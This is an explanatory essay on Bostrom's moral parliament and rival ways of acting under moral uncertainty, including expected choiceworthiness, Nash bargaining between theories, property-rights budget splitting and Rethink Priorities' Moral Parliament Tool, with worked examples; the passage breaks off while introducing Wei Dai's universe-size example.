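# The moral parliament: deciding under moral uncertainty by imagined bargaining between moral theories

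## What problem is the moral parliament meant to solve, and how does it work?

The moral parliament is a procedure for deciding what to do when you don't know which moral theory is true. You imagine a parliament in which every theory you find plausible has delegates, with more delegates for theories you think are more likely to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, each representing only one theory, and you do what they decide. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the idea in 2009, after developing it with his colleague Toby Ord. Other writers have since modelled the bargaining mathematically, used the idea to divide charitable budgets, and proposed it as a way to decide what values AI systems should have.

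### Moral uncertainty and the rival rules

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory or basic moral claim is true, rather than about ordinary facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 to spend. She can eat at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows exactly what the money could do, but she doesn't know whether she has to donate it, because she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and learning more about bed nets would not resolve that.

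The question of how to act under moral uncertainty is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2024), by Christian Tarsney, Teruji Thomas and William MacAskill, describes a seventeenth-century quarrel about it among Catholic theologians. Jansenists held that you should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Jesuits were more permissive, and some allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the question only towards the end of the twentieth century. Some, including Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden, think there is no problem to solve, because they hold that what you ought to do depends on the true moral principles and your beliefs about ordinary facts, not on your doubts about morality. Many others find this hard to accept,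 since people have to act without knowing for certain which principles are true.

If your moral doubts matter, you need a rule for acting on them. All the usual rules start from your credences, the probabilities you assign to each moral theory being true.

The simplest is My Favourite Theory, under which you follow the theory you have the most credence in and ignore the rest. But the result depends on how you count theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism, who notices that utilitarianism comes in ten slightly different versions, all equally plausible. Each version now has 9% and egoism has 10%, so egoism is the favourite. The rule can therefore require an act that this person is 90% sure is wrong.

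My Favourite Option avoids this by adding up credence behind each option and choosing the option most likely to be permissible. The ten versions of utilitarianism count together whenever they agree. But the rule takes no account of how much is at stake. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, gives a case with two theories and two options. Fill in credences of 55% and 45%. The first option is worth 5 according to the likelier theory and 1 according to the other, and the second option is worth 4 according to both. My Favourite Option picks the first, gaining one unit if the likelier theory is true and losing three if it is false. (With only two theories, My Favourite Theory picks it as well.)

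Maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, brings the stakes in. Choiceworthiness is how good an option is by the lights of one theory, expressed as a number where the theory allows it. You multiply each theory's number for an option by your credence in the theory, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest sum:

expected choiceworthiness of A = Σ (credence in theory *i*) × (choiceworthiness of A according to theory *i*)

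In the case above, the first option scores 0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × 1 = 3.2 and the second scores 4, so MEC picks the second, which seems sensible. But this calculation works only if a unit on one theory's scale is the same size as a unit on the other's, and philosophers have no agreed method for making such intertheoretic comparisons. For example, someone who could kill one innocent person to save five might be torn between utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely prohibits killing the innocent. To apply MEC, they must know whether four extra deaths are worse according to utilitarianism than one killing is according to the prohibition, and it is not obvious that this question makes sense.

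MEC is also vulnerable to fanaticism, in which a theory with tiny credence decides everything because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. MacAskill and colleagues, who defend MEC, discuss the case of Doug, who could save ten lives by telling a lie. Doug has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. One per cent of minus infinity is still minus infinity, so MEC rules out the lie however many lives it would save. Doug should presumably also give some credence to a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, and then MEC gives no verdict. MacAskill and colleagues answer mainly that tiny chances of vast outcomes are a problem for decision theory in general, and that whatever solves the general problem will probably solve this one.

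### Bostrom's proposal

Bostrom had already raised the difficulty of comparing moral theories in *Moral uncertainty* (2009), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He asked why you could not handle moral uncertainty with expected utility theory, the standard method for choosing under uncertainty about facts. One reason is that many moral theories deny that you should always maximize expected utility. But the method runs into trouble even among theories that judge acts purely by their consequences. For example, total utilitarianism tells you to maximize the sum of happiness, while average utilitarianism tells you to maximize happiness per person. Suppose an act adds 5 units to the total but lowers the average by 2, perhaps by creating a happy person who is less happy than the people already alive. How confident in total utilitarianism must you be before you should do it?

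You cannot just weigh the 5 against the 2. In a world of eight billion people, giving a thousand people one unit of happiness each raises the total by 1,000 units and the average by one eight-millionth of a unit. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, then, as Gustafsson points out, average utilitarianism has almost no influence on most choices. Any other exchange rate looks arbitrary. Even so, these theories are relatively easy to compare, because both deal in sums of happiness. Bostrom wanted a method that could also include theories of duty, contract and virtue.

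He suggested replacing the sum with a negotiation. Each theory is given delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues, and then they vote. Delegates from a theory with few seats can still win on the issues they care about most by giving up influence on issues that matter more to others.

Bostrom illustrated this with a person who has 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism, the view that you should pursue only your own satisfaction. My Favourite Theory would have this person live entirely selfishly. MEC might have them live entirely for others, if the stakes are large enough according to utilitarianism. In the parliament, the egoist delegates get their way on nearly everything but make concessions on the issues that matter most to the utilitarian delegates. The person might donate part of their income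 to research on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) and otherwise live for themselves.

Bostrom called the model "a kind of metaphor" that was "a bit under-determined", and said that he and Ord did not think it literally correct. He listed some of the gaps in a later comment, reproduced in the LessWrong forum post *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. The delegates should not blackmail one another, but he had no full account of what that rules out, and he had not defined who sets the agenda. Newberry and Ord date the idea to 2006 and describe their 2021 report, issued by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as its first formal presentation.

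### The lottery the delegates wrongly expect

The 2009 post was more exact about voting. Under ordinary majority voting, a theory with 51 of 100 delegates would win every vote, so its delegates would have no reason to bargain with the others. The parliament would then reach the same decisions as My Favourite Theory.

Bostrom and Ord therefore gave the delegates a false belief. The delegates think that a lottery will settle each vote, and that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so 30 votes out of 100 would give an option a 30% chance. They bargain and vote accordingly, but there is no lottery, and the option with the most votes wins.

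A small example shows how this gives a majority a reason to bargain. Suppose theory M has 60 delegates and theory N has 40, and they must choose among three options. Each theory scores the options on its own scale from 0 to 100.

| Option | Score according to M | Score according to N |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 |
| C | 80 | 80 |

If each side votes for its favourite, M's delegates expect a 60% chance of A, which is worth 60 to them, and N's delegates expect a 40% chance of B, worth 40 to them. If everyone votes for C, each side gets 80 on its own scale, so they agree to do that and C wins unanimously. If M's delegates had known the real rule, they would have voted for A, and M would have got 100 and N nothing. Neither side compares M's units with N's. Each only has to compare a certain outcome with a gamble, although this still requires more from a theory than a ranking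 of options.

The minority is protected only when there is a bargain that the majority also likes. If M's score for C were 50 instead of 80, its delegates would prefer the gamble, which they value at 60. Both sides would then vote for their favourites, and A would win outright because the real rule counts only votes. A commenter in the *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* thread described the extreme case, with one decision, two options and nothing to trade. Option A is a tiny bit better according to the slightly likelier theory and vastly worse according to the other. The parliament picks A because it ignores the stakes, the same flaw that ruled out My Favourite Option. The commenter thought this a bad outcome, and one that might really arise for somebody making a last decision on their deathbed.

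A reader of Bostrom's original post found a different weakness, caused by the delegates' false belief that a lottery will decide the outcome. Suppose 89 delegates all regard option X as a disaster but have slightly different favourites among nine other options, so none gets more than ten votes. The remaining 11 delegates vote for X, and it wins, although you are 89% sure that it is a disaster. The 89 would have united behind one of the nine if they had known that the option with the most votes would win, but they expect X to have an 11% chance however they divide their votes. One solution is to let delegates vote for mixtures, such as an equal chance of each of the nine, which all 89 could support.

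The lottery isn't held for real because, as Newberry and Ord note, an option that almost every delegate opposes would sometimes win. They admit that the members of an actual parliament would soon realize the lottery wasn't real, but imaginary delegates know only what you stipulate.

### Newberry and Ord's voting rules

Newberry and Ord regard the moral parliament as a family of procedures, since you could run it with any voting system, but they recommend one version. In the simplest case there are 100 delegates, one for each percentage point of credence. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before the vote comes a period of negotiation, in which delegates may trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, put forward new options, or agree to back a compromise. They then cast their ballots under what they believe to be proportional chances voting, the lottery just described, and the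 option with the most votes wins. (Other philosophers drop the voting altogether and calculate the outcome directly, for instance with the Nash bargaining solution, a formula from game theory.)

These rules address some of the complaints against the rival methods. Splitting utilitarianism's 90 delegates equally among ten versions of it makes no difference, provided they all favour the same option. A theory's power comes from its credence alone, so its delegates cannot gain influence by treating every issue as a catastrophe and can only choose where to use their votes.

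The remaining question is what to put on the parliament's agenda, which Bostrom admitted he had not settled. You could convene the parliament for a single meal, for your dinners in general, or just once to cover every choice you will ever face. A wider decision gives the delegates more to trade and makes your choices less likely to clash with one another, but it also makes it harder to work out what the delegates would agree on. Newberry and Ord settle for the common-sense approach of convening the parliament when the moral stakes are more than trivial and the options are fairly clear. This is practical advice, but it leaves a good deal open, because how much a theory with few delegates can win depends on what else is up for trade.

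### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord test the rules on the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four views. Under Human Welfare, only human wellbeing matters. Under Vertebrate Welfare, the welfare of animals such as pigs also matters, but that of clams is negligible. Under Animal Welfare, the welfare of clams matters too. The fourth, No Pork, is a rule against ever eating pork.

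| View | Kira's credence | Dishes she may order, according to this view |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40% | Only the pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30% | Only the linguine |
| Animal Welfare | 10% | Only the curry |
| No Pork | 20% | The linguine or the curry |

In the table, Human Welfare has the most credence, so My Favourite Theory picks the pork pie. My Favourite Option picks the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible (30 + 20), against 40% for the pie and 30% for the curry.

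The table does not settle which dish MEC or the parliament would choose, because it does not record how strongly each theory favours one dish over another. Newberry and Ord acknowledge this and offer their own judgements. They think MEC would probably favour the curry, because only a little of Kira's pleasure is at stake according to Human Welfare, while pork, slaughter or both are serious matters on the other three views. They expect negotiation in the parliament to lead towards the curry too, because sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie, the ten from Animal Welfare strongly oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly opposes the curry.

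The verdict on the parliament is the less certain of the two. Suppose the Human Welfare delegates score the pie at 10, the linguine at 9 and the curry at 0, and the No Pork delegates are indifferent between the linguine and the curry, so they would split their votes evenly without a deal. The expected lottery would then give the pie a 40% chance, the linguine 40% and the curry 20%, which is worth 7.6 to Human Welfare. If Human Welfare, Vertebrate Welfare and No Pork all back the linguine, it has a 90% chance, which is worth 8.1 to Human Welfare, and the pie no longer has any chance, which benefits the other two parties. All three gain from the deal, so Kira orders the linguine. The ten Animal Welfare delegates have nothing to offer that would break up the deal, unless the parliament is also deciding another issue on which they could make a concession.

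## How is a bargain between moral theories calculated, and how does it divide a budget?

Newberry and Ord had to guess what Kira's delegates would agree on. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replaced this guesswork with a formula in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019). In the 2024 version, they present it as a way to make Bostrom's parliament precise.

### The Nash formula

The players are the moral theories you have some credence in. They bargain over your options and over lotteries between those options, such as a 30% chance of one and a 70% chance of another. Each theory gives every option a score, and a lottery's score is the average of its outcomes' scores, weighted by their probabilities. Some theories treat risk differently, for instance by judging a lottery only by its worst possible outcome, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say they don't know how to include these.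 You measure each theory's gain from a default outcome, called the disagreement point.

You then choose the option *a* with the highest value of

Π (uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^pᵢ

where uᵢ(a) is the score of *a* according to theory *i*, dᵢ is the score of the default according to the same theory, and pᵢ is your credence in it. In words, you work out each theory's gain over the default, raise it to the power of your credence in the theory, and multiply the results. An option that any theory ranks below the default is out of the running.

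The gains are multiplied because, as the mathematician John Nash proved in 1950, this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The parties never pass over a deal that would be better for one of them and worse for nobody. Parties in identical positions do equally well. Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the result, and neither does rescaling one party's scores. Multiplication also favours even gains. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives an example in which a deal that gains each of two parties 4 beats one that gains them 2 and 6, because the product is 16 rather than 12. Nash's original rule treats the parties as equals, but the exponents give more influence to theories you find more plausible.

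The formula needs no common scale. If you multiply all of one theory's scores by ten, its gain from every option grows tenfold, so the product for every option grows by the same factor and the ranking doesn't change. Adding a constant to all of a theory's scores doesn't change the ranking either, because the constant cancels when you subtract the default. So you don't have to decide whether a unit of total happiness matters as much as a unit of average happiness.

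Splitting a theory into identical copies doesn't change the result, because exponents add when you multiply powers of the same number. If you replace one theory that has 90% of your credence with ten copies that have 9% each, the ten equal factors raised to the power 0.09 multiply to the original factor raised to the power 0.9. Under My Favourite Theory, splitting a theory this way can change the result.

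### Two examples

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a choice between three options, which two theories score at (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). The default is (0, 0). If you have 50% credence in each theory, the middle option comes to 0.7. Each of the others comes to zero, because one theory gains nothing, and a coin flip between them comes to 0.5. The middle option wins for any credence in the first theory from 30% to 70%. Outside that range the bargain shifts gradually. At 80%, for example, the best choice is a lottery with a one-third chance of the first theory's favourite and a two-thirds chance of the middle option.

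Lotteries also help in the earlier case where theory M's 60 delegates refused to compromise on C and outvoted theory N's 40. Options A, B and C scored 100, 0 and 50 under M, and 0, 100 and 80 under N. With a default of zero for both theories, the Nash formula gives a 20% chance of A and an 80% chance of C, which has an expected score of 60 under M and 64 under N.

The second example is a budget. You have $100 to divide between a poverty charity and an animal charity. You have 75% credence in a theory on which only the poverty charity does any good, and 25% in a theory on which only the animal charity does. Each extra dollar does as much good as the last. If *x* dollars go to the poverty charity, and the default is again zero for both theories, you maximize

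x^0.75 × (100 − x)^0.25

A $50/$50 split comes to 50, a $90/$10 split to about 52, and a $75/$25 split to about 57, which is the maximum. With linear values like these, the shares match your credences. (A lottery that gives the poverty charity the whole $100 with a probability of 75% does exactly as well by the formula, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count against it.)

### What should the default be?

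In these examples the default was simply zero. In a real negotiation, the default is what would happen if the talks failed. But moral theories don't really negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates and do not choose between them:

- the worst available outcome for each theory, even if no single option is the worst for all of them;
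- the "random dictator", a lottery in which each theory's chance of getting its favourite option equals your credence in it;
- some fixed outcome, such as doing nothing.

The baseline for measuring gains affects the bargain. The random dictator would be worth 60 to M and 40 to N. If you measure gains from those values instead of from zero, the chance of A in the final bargain rises from 20% to 38%, because M has less to lose if the talks fail and so is in a stronger position.

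Even in the simple budget, the split depends on the default. Suppose each theory holds that a dollar given to the other's favourite charity does a fifth as much good as a dollar given to its own. If the default is each theory's worst available outcome, with all the money going to the other charity, the split is still $75/$25. If the default is doing nothing, the split becomes $87.50/$12.50, because each theory now gains something from any division, so the formula penalizes a lopsided one less.

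A different default can also reverse a choice between two options. Suppose you divide your credence equally between a view that counts suffering everywhere and a view that counts only what happens nearby. Compared with the status quo, option A is worth 2 on the first view and 10 on the second, while option B is worth 4 and 6. The products are 20 and 24, so B wins. Suppose the default is instead the worst possible outcome, which is vastly worse than the status quo on the first view and only slightly worse on the second. A is now worth 10,002 and 12, and B is worth 10,004 and 8. The products are about 120,000 and 80,000, so A wins. The differences in value between A and B are the same in both cases, but the formula responds to proportional changes in each view's gain. Choosing B over A doubles the first view's gain when it is measured from the status quo, but hardly changes it when it is measured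 from the worst outcome.

Something similar can happen by accident if the default is the worst available outcome, because adding a worse option then changes the default. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a grant-maker, Abdullah, who has four applications and is undecided between utilitarianism for all species and utilitarianism for humans only.

| Application | Score, all species | Score, humans only |
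|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the rat experiments, but including them as an option changes the result. Without them, the default is 10 for the all-species theory and 0 for the humans-only theory, and with equal credences Abdullah should fund the disease project (5 × 9 = 45). With them, the all-species default falls to −50, and the cash transfers win by 600 to 585. Adding an option that is terrible for animals has moved the money away from the project that is better for them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take cases like this as a reason to ignore such options when setting the default, and to count only options that you can't improve for one theory without making things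 worse for another. This rule excludes the rat experiments, but it doesn't settle whether the default should be the worst outcome, the random dictator or doing nothing.

### Giving each theory its own money

Another approach starts from the way of dividing a budget that seems right and bases the default on it. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, describes an investment banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours helping future generations by fighting climate change. Lloyd thinks it is appropriate for her to divide her donations between the two causes in the same proportions. Kaczmarek and colleagues share this intuition and think it is widespread. They add that it already influences much real giving, since the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have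 promised to give away billions of dollars, apparently on this principle.

The usual rules rarely give this result. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both send everything to global health. MEC does the same if, for example, each theory rates its own cause five times as highly per dollar and the two scales are comparable. The Nash formula gives 60/40 when values are linear, but Lloyd shows that the split changes if one theory is risk-averse. Suppose the health theory's score is the square root of the share that goes to health. Health then gets only about half of the money if the default is the random dictator, and about 43% if the default is the worst outcome. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should lose money for being risk-averse. The objection is less convincing if the square root reflects diminishing returns, because half of the budget would then achieve 71% of what the whole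 budget could, and the next dollar might well do more elsewhere.

Lloyd considers the worry that the intuition in favor of splitting is just a bad habit. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, and they put four-fifths into stocks if the numbers are reversed. He replies that his intuition about charity survives reflection, while his intuitions about investing do not. He also points out that someone who bets on many rolls of a die can expect good and bad luck to even out, but someone who acts on a false moral theory will be wrong in the same way every time. This is a reason to doubt that moral uncertainty works like gambling, though it doesn't by itself show that each theory's share of the budget should equal your credence in it.

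In Lloyd's property rights theory, each moral theory has a representative who owns a share of your resources in proportion to your credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or trade with one another, and you carry out their combined decisions. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) explored a similar idea earlier, and Kaczmarek and colleagues call their version the Moral Marketplace Theory. In the banker's case, neither representative has anything to offer the other, so she splits her money 60/40.

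Trade matters when a simple split would be wasteful. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine Jane, who is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. One representative would fund a fertility programme and the other a contraception programme, and the two would cancel out. Both also see some value in malaria nets. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the fractions of Jane's money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the scores are:

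total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

The default, which is what would happen without a deal, is an even split between fertility and contraception, and it scores zero on both views. If all the money goes to malaria nets, each side gains 3, and no other division gives a higher product of the two gains. Both representatives agree to this, although neither would have chosen it if it had decided alone.

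Representatives can also trade across time. Lloyd gives a case in which the representatives of two equally plausible theories each control half of a budget now and half of another budget later. One theory has much more at stake in the first decision, and the other in the second. Both theories score 750 if each representative spends only their own half each time, but 1,100 if each hands over control of the decision that matters less to their theory.

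Delegates in the parliament also trade votes in this way, but there a minority of 40 delegates out of 100 controls no money of its own. They get concessions only because the majority wrongly believes that there will be a lottery, and the banker's case shows how easily this can fail. If the delegates value money linearly, a 60/40 split is worth exactly as much to each side as the lottery they expect, so neither side gains by agreeing to it. If they vote for their favourites instead, global health gets everything. On Lloyd's approach, the climate representative spends 40% of the money whether or not anyone agrees.

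Ownership is harder to apply when you can't divide the thing at stake. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a person who has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% in a theory that forbids it. A partial push would satisfy neither theory. For such cases, Lloyd gives each theory a chance of deciding that equals your credence in it, and lets the theories' representatives trade these chances before the draw. If they made no deal, this person would have a 10% chance of being told to push. Lloyd, unlike Bostrom, intends the result of the draw to be binding. Kaczmarek and colleagues think the person should simply not push.

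Lloyd also drops the Nash formula, because he wants to include theories that don't handle risk by averaging. Among the deals that would benefit everyone, his rule picks the one whose lowest place in any representative's ranking is highest. Kaczmarek and colleagues keep the Nash formula and use the proportional split as the default.

### The Moral Parliament Tool

You can try several of these methods on the same budget with the Moral Parliament Tool, a web application that the research organisation Rethink Priorities released in 2024. You fill a parliament with delegates for different worldviews, choose charitable projects, and pick a method for dividing the money. Each worldview combines a moral theory with an attitude to risk.

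The tool calculates how much each worldview favours each project. A worldview has weights, usually between 0 and 1, for such things as humans, fish, people who don't yet exist, pleasure, justice, and avoiding harm as opposed to creating benefits. A project has a scale, which is how much good it would do if it succeeded and you fully valued all its effects. It also has figures for who and what benefits, and for the chances that it fails or backfires. If a project has a scale of 1,000 and 90% of its benefits go to future people, a worldview that gives future people no weight would count only 100, before any adjustment for the other factors.

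Rethink Priorities used the tool to model the effective altruism community, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good. In a 2019 survey of the community, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other forms of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules. Rethink Priorities therefore gave two-thirds of the seats in the model parliament to varieties of utilitarianism. The parliament had nine projects to fund, three each in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

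| Method | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Preventing global catastrophes |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | Spread across causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace | Spread very widely |
| Nash bargaining | Spread very widely, much like the marketplace |

The same delegates, with the same opinions, produced all of these results, and some of the contrast comes from how the methods work. Ranked choice voting can fund only one project because the delegates vote on projects, not on ways of dividing the money. In the tool's moral marketplace, each worldview spends its own share of the budget. Nash bargaining also lets worldviews make deals, but the two methods give similar results because few deals improve on separate spending when most worldviews have a project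 that suits them well. Rethink Priorities assumed that each project does less good per dollar as it gets more money, which favors spreading the budget, but found the same general pattern without that assumption.

The results also depend heavily on the estimates for each project. One of the hypothetical charities, the Cassandra Fund, campaigns to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival. In a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, it did poorly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When Rethink Priorities made the project's scale ten times larger, MEC and Nash bargaining both favoured it, but approval voting still did not. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten would not change the Nash result, but multiplying only one project's score makes that project more attractive relative to the rest.

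None of this is good evidence about where to give. All 19 projects in the original tool are hypothetical, and Rethink Priorities chose the projects' default scales partly so that each worldview would rank them in a plausible order. The team spent many hours discussing the numbers and found it hard to agree. The survey asked people which moral view they identified with most, not how they divided their credence between views, so the model represents disagreement within a community better than one person's doubts. Since 2025 users have been able to load their own worldviews and projects from a spreadsheet, for example to divide a budget between chickens, fish, shrimp and insects, but they still have to supply the scores.

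Deontology fits the scheme least well. The tool's Kantian gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, cares about justice but not pleasure, and strongly dislikes risk. But as Rethink Priorities acknowledges, deontologists may be more concerned with what is permissible than with how much value a project has. If a Kantian thought a project violated somebody's rights, they would want it off the list, but the tool can only give it a low score.

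## Does the parliament decide better than maximizing expected choiceworthiness?

### Compromise

In Rethink Priorities' model, maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) concentrated the budget on shrimp welfare and AI risk, while Nash bargaining spread it widely. Newberry and Ord consider the parliament's tendency to compromise an advantage. They describe two theories and two options, where each option is excellent according to one theory and barely conscionable according to the other. Neither option seems acceptable, and you would want to choose a third option if it were fairly good according to both theories.

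Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) has trouble picking a compromise between two theories. On a graph with each option's score under one theory on the horizontal axis and its score under the other on the vertical axis, options with the same expected choiceworthiness lie on a straight line. The slope of that line depends on your credences and on how you compare the theories' units. If the compromise lies below the line joining the two extreme options, MEC never picks it, whatever the slope. If it lies slightly above, MEC picks it only for a narrow range of slopes.

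Newberry and Ord give no numbers, so suppose that option A is worth 10 according to the first theory and 1 according to the second, option B is worth 1 and 10, and you have 50% credence in each theory. Without a deal, the delegates expect an even lottery between A and B, which is worth 5.5 to each side. If they maximize expected value, they reject a compromise worth 5 to each side and accept one worth 6. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness gives the same results if the theories share a scale, because A and B both average 5.5. The delegates would accept the compromise worth 5, which maximizing expected choiceworthiness rejects, only if they were risk-averse.

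Multiplying all of the second theory's scores by ten makes the two methods disagree. A then averages 10, B averages 50.5 and the better compromise averages 33, so MEC picks B, but the delegates still choose the compromise. MEC agrees with them only if a unit on the second theory's scale is worth between 0.8 and 1.25 units on the first's. The parliament's advantage in this case is therefore that it doesn't need an exchange rate between the two scales.

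One version of MEC doesn't need one either. It rescales the scores so that every theory's have the same spread, then maximizes expected choiceworthiness. The spread could be measured by the range from best to worst, or by the variance, which depends on how far the scores lie from their average. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord compared such methods in 2020 and favoured variance. Multiplying a theory's scores by ten also increases their spread, so the rescaling cancels the multiplication and this version of MEC picks the compromise in both cases.

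Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat equal-spread MEC as the main rival to bargaining, and it has some of the same faults. In the earlier example, Abdullah's grant moved from eradicating a disease to cash transfers when somebody proposed injecting rats with random chemicals. It also moves if he equalizes the variance. The rat experiments are so bad for animals that, after rescaling, the other projects score almost the same on the all-species theory. As before, the remedy is to ignore such options, in this case when measuring the spread.

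### Fanaticism

Suppose you have 1% credence in a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Under ordinary MEC, that theory could determine most of what you do. In the parliament it has one delegate out of a hundred, and it would still have only one if, on that theory, killing an insect were as bad as killing a million people.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) proves that MEC is always open to this kind of takeover. Whatever theories and options you start with, and however small a credence you pick, some extra theory held at that credence would dictate your choice. The paper's example is a firefighting robot that can either protect one person it can see or break into another room that has a 50% chance of containing four people. The robot has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which favours the four,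 and 1% in a theory on which abandoning the visible person is a grave wrong. The second theory's scores are in the thousands and the utilitarian scores are 1 or 2, so under MEC the robot protects the one person.

Szabo and colleagues suggest either discarding the most extreme scores before averaging or replacing the average with the median, weighted by credence. The median is immune to fanaticism, but any theory with more than half of your credence then determines every decision, however much is at stake according to the others. Both methods also need a common scale, which bargaining does not.

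The Nash formula isn't completely immune. It measures gains from a default, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found that with a badly chosen default, a theory with 1% credence can determine the decision. Suppose the gains are as follows.

| Option | Gain according to the 99% theory | Gain according to the 1% theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,001 | 1 |
| B | 1,000 | 11 |

The formula gives A a score of about 934 and B about 956, so it picks B even though you are 99% sure that A is better. No lottery between them scores higher than B. The default is a disaster according to the 99% theory but only slightly worse than A according to the 1% theory, so choosing B over A hardly reduces the 99% theory's gain over the default but multiplies the 1% theory's gain by eleven. If the default were the worst available outcome for each theory, the formula would choose a lottery with a 99% chance of A. Greaves and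 Cotton-Barratt are unsure whether any realistic case has a default as lopsided as the one in the table.

They also doubt that a theory with low credence should always be overruled. Someone who is almost certain that only consequences matter might still be right to refuse to kill one person for a slightly greater good. MEC allows this caution, but it can also make morality very demanding. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine George, who has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car but could donate the money to save a child's life. He is fairly confident in common-sense morality, which permits either choice, but has some credence in a utilitarian view that requires him to donate. If the two choices are equally good under common-sense morality, even a slight credence in the utilitarian view is enough for MEC to require him to give everything. Under their Moral Marketplace Theory, George may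 give everything or only a share equal to his credence in utilitarianism, and spend the rest on a car.

The parliament can be too permissive, though. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who likes meat only very slightly more than vegetarian food, and who has 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is as bad as cannibalism. It seems right for this person to skip the meat. But if there is no compromise dish and no other issue on which to trade votes, the 60% of delegates who slightly prefer meat outvote the other 40%.

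### One decision or many?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the case of Jenny to show how much the size of the agenda matters. Jenny faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She is equally divided between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The table lists the utilitarian score first.

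| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund work on extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The donation matters far more than the killing according to utilitarianism, and far less according to common-sense morality. If Jenny puts both choices into one bargain, she follows each theory on the choice that matters more according to that theory. She lets the two die and funds the work on extinction risk, and this combination is worth 9 on both theories.

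If Jenny takes the choices separately, then under the Nash formula she tosses a coin for each. Each choice has only two options, each theory favours a different one, and nothing in the calculation shows that the other choice matters more. The two coin tosses are worth zero on average on both theories. One time in four, Jenny kills someone and gives the money to homeless people, which is worth −9 on both.

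Newberry and Ord raise the same problem for delegates who vote. If the parliament meets separately for each decision, it can make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another series it could have made. To avoid the problem entirely, the parliament would have to meet once to settle your whole life, and nobody could work out what it would decide.

MEC gives Jenny the same answer either way. Killing the one person gains 1 according to utilitarianism and loses 19 according to common-sense morality, so she shouldn't do it. Funding work on extinction risk gains 19 and loses 1, so she should fund it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this an important point in MEC's favour. But it holds for equal-spread MEC only if you fix the scale over a wide range of choices. If you rescale the theories for each choice, the 1 and the 19 become equal and Jenny is back to tossing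 coins. Newberry and Ord note that the two dilemmas are closely related.

Kaczmarek and colleagues replied in 2025 that the size of the bundle need not be arbitrary. They propose that your options at any moment are the plans you can decide on then, a view they call decisionism. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should choose among them in a single decision. Nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so nobody has to convene the parliament to choose one.

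This seems right for Jenny, but it only helps with decisions she can foresee. If the chance to donate arises unexpectedly ten years after the killing, she has to make each choice separately and could still end up with the combination worth −9 on both theories.

Another question is whether the delegates should bargain over situations that you now know will never arise. Wei Dai (2014), in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care*, considered a parliament that bargains before you learn how large the universe is. Suppose half the delegates are total utilitarians and half are egoists, and the universe is equally likely to be small or vast. The utilitarians think control over a vast universe would be worth a million times as much as control over a small one, because it could hold many more happy lives. The size makes no difference to the egoists.

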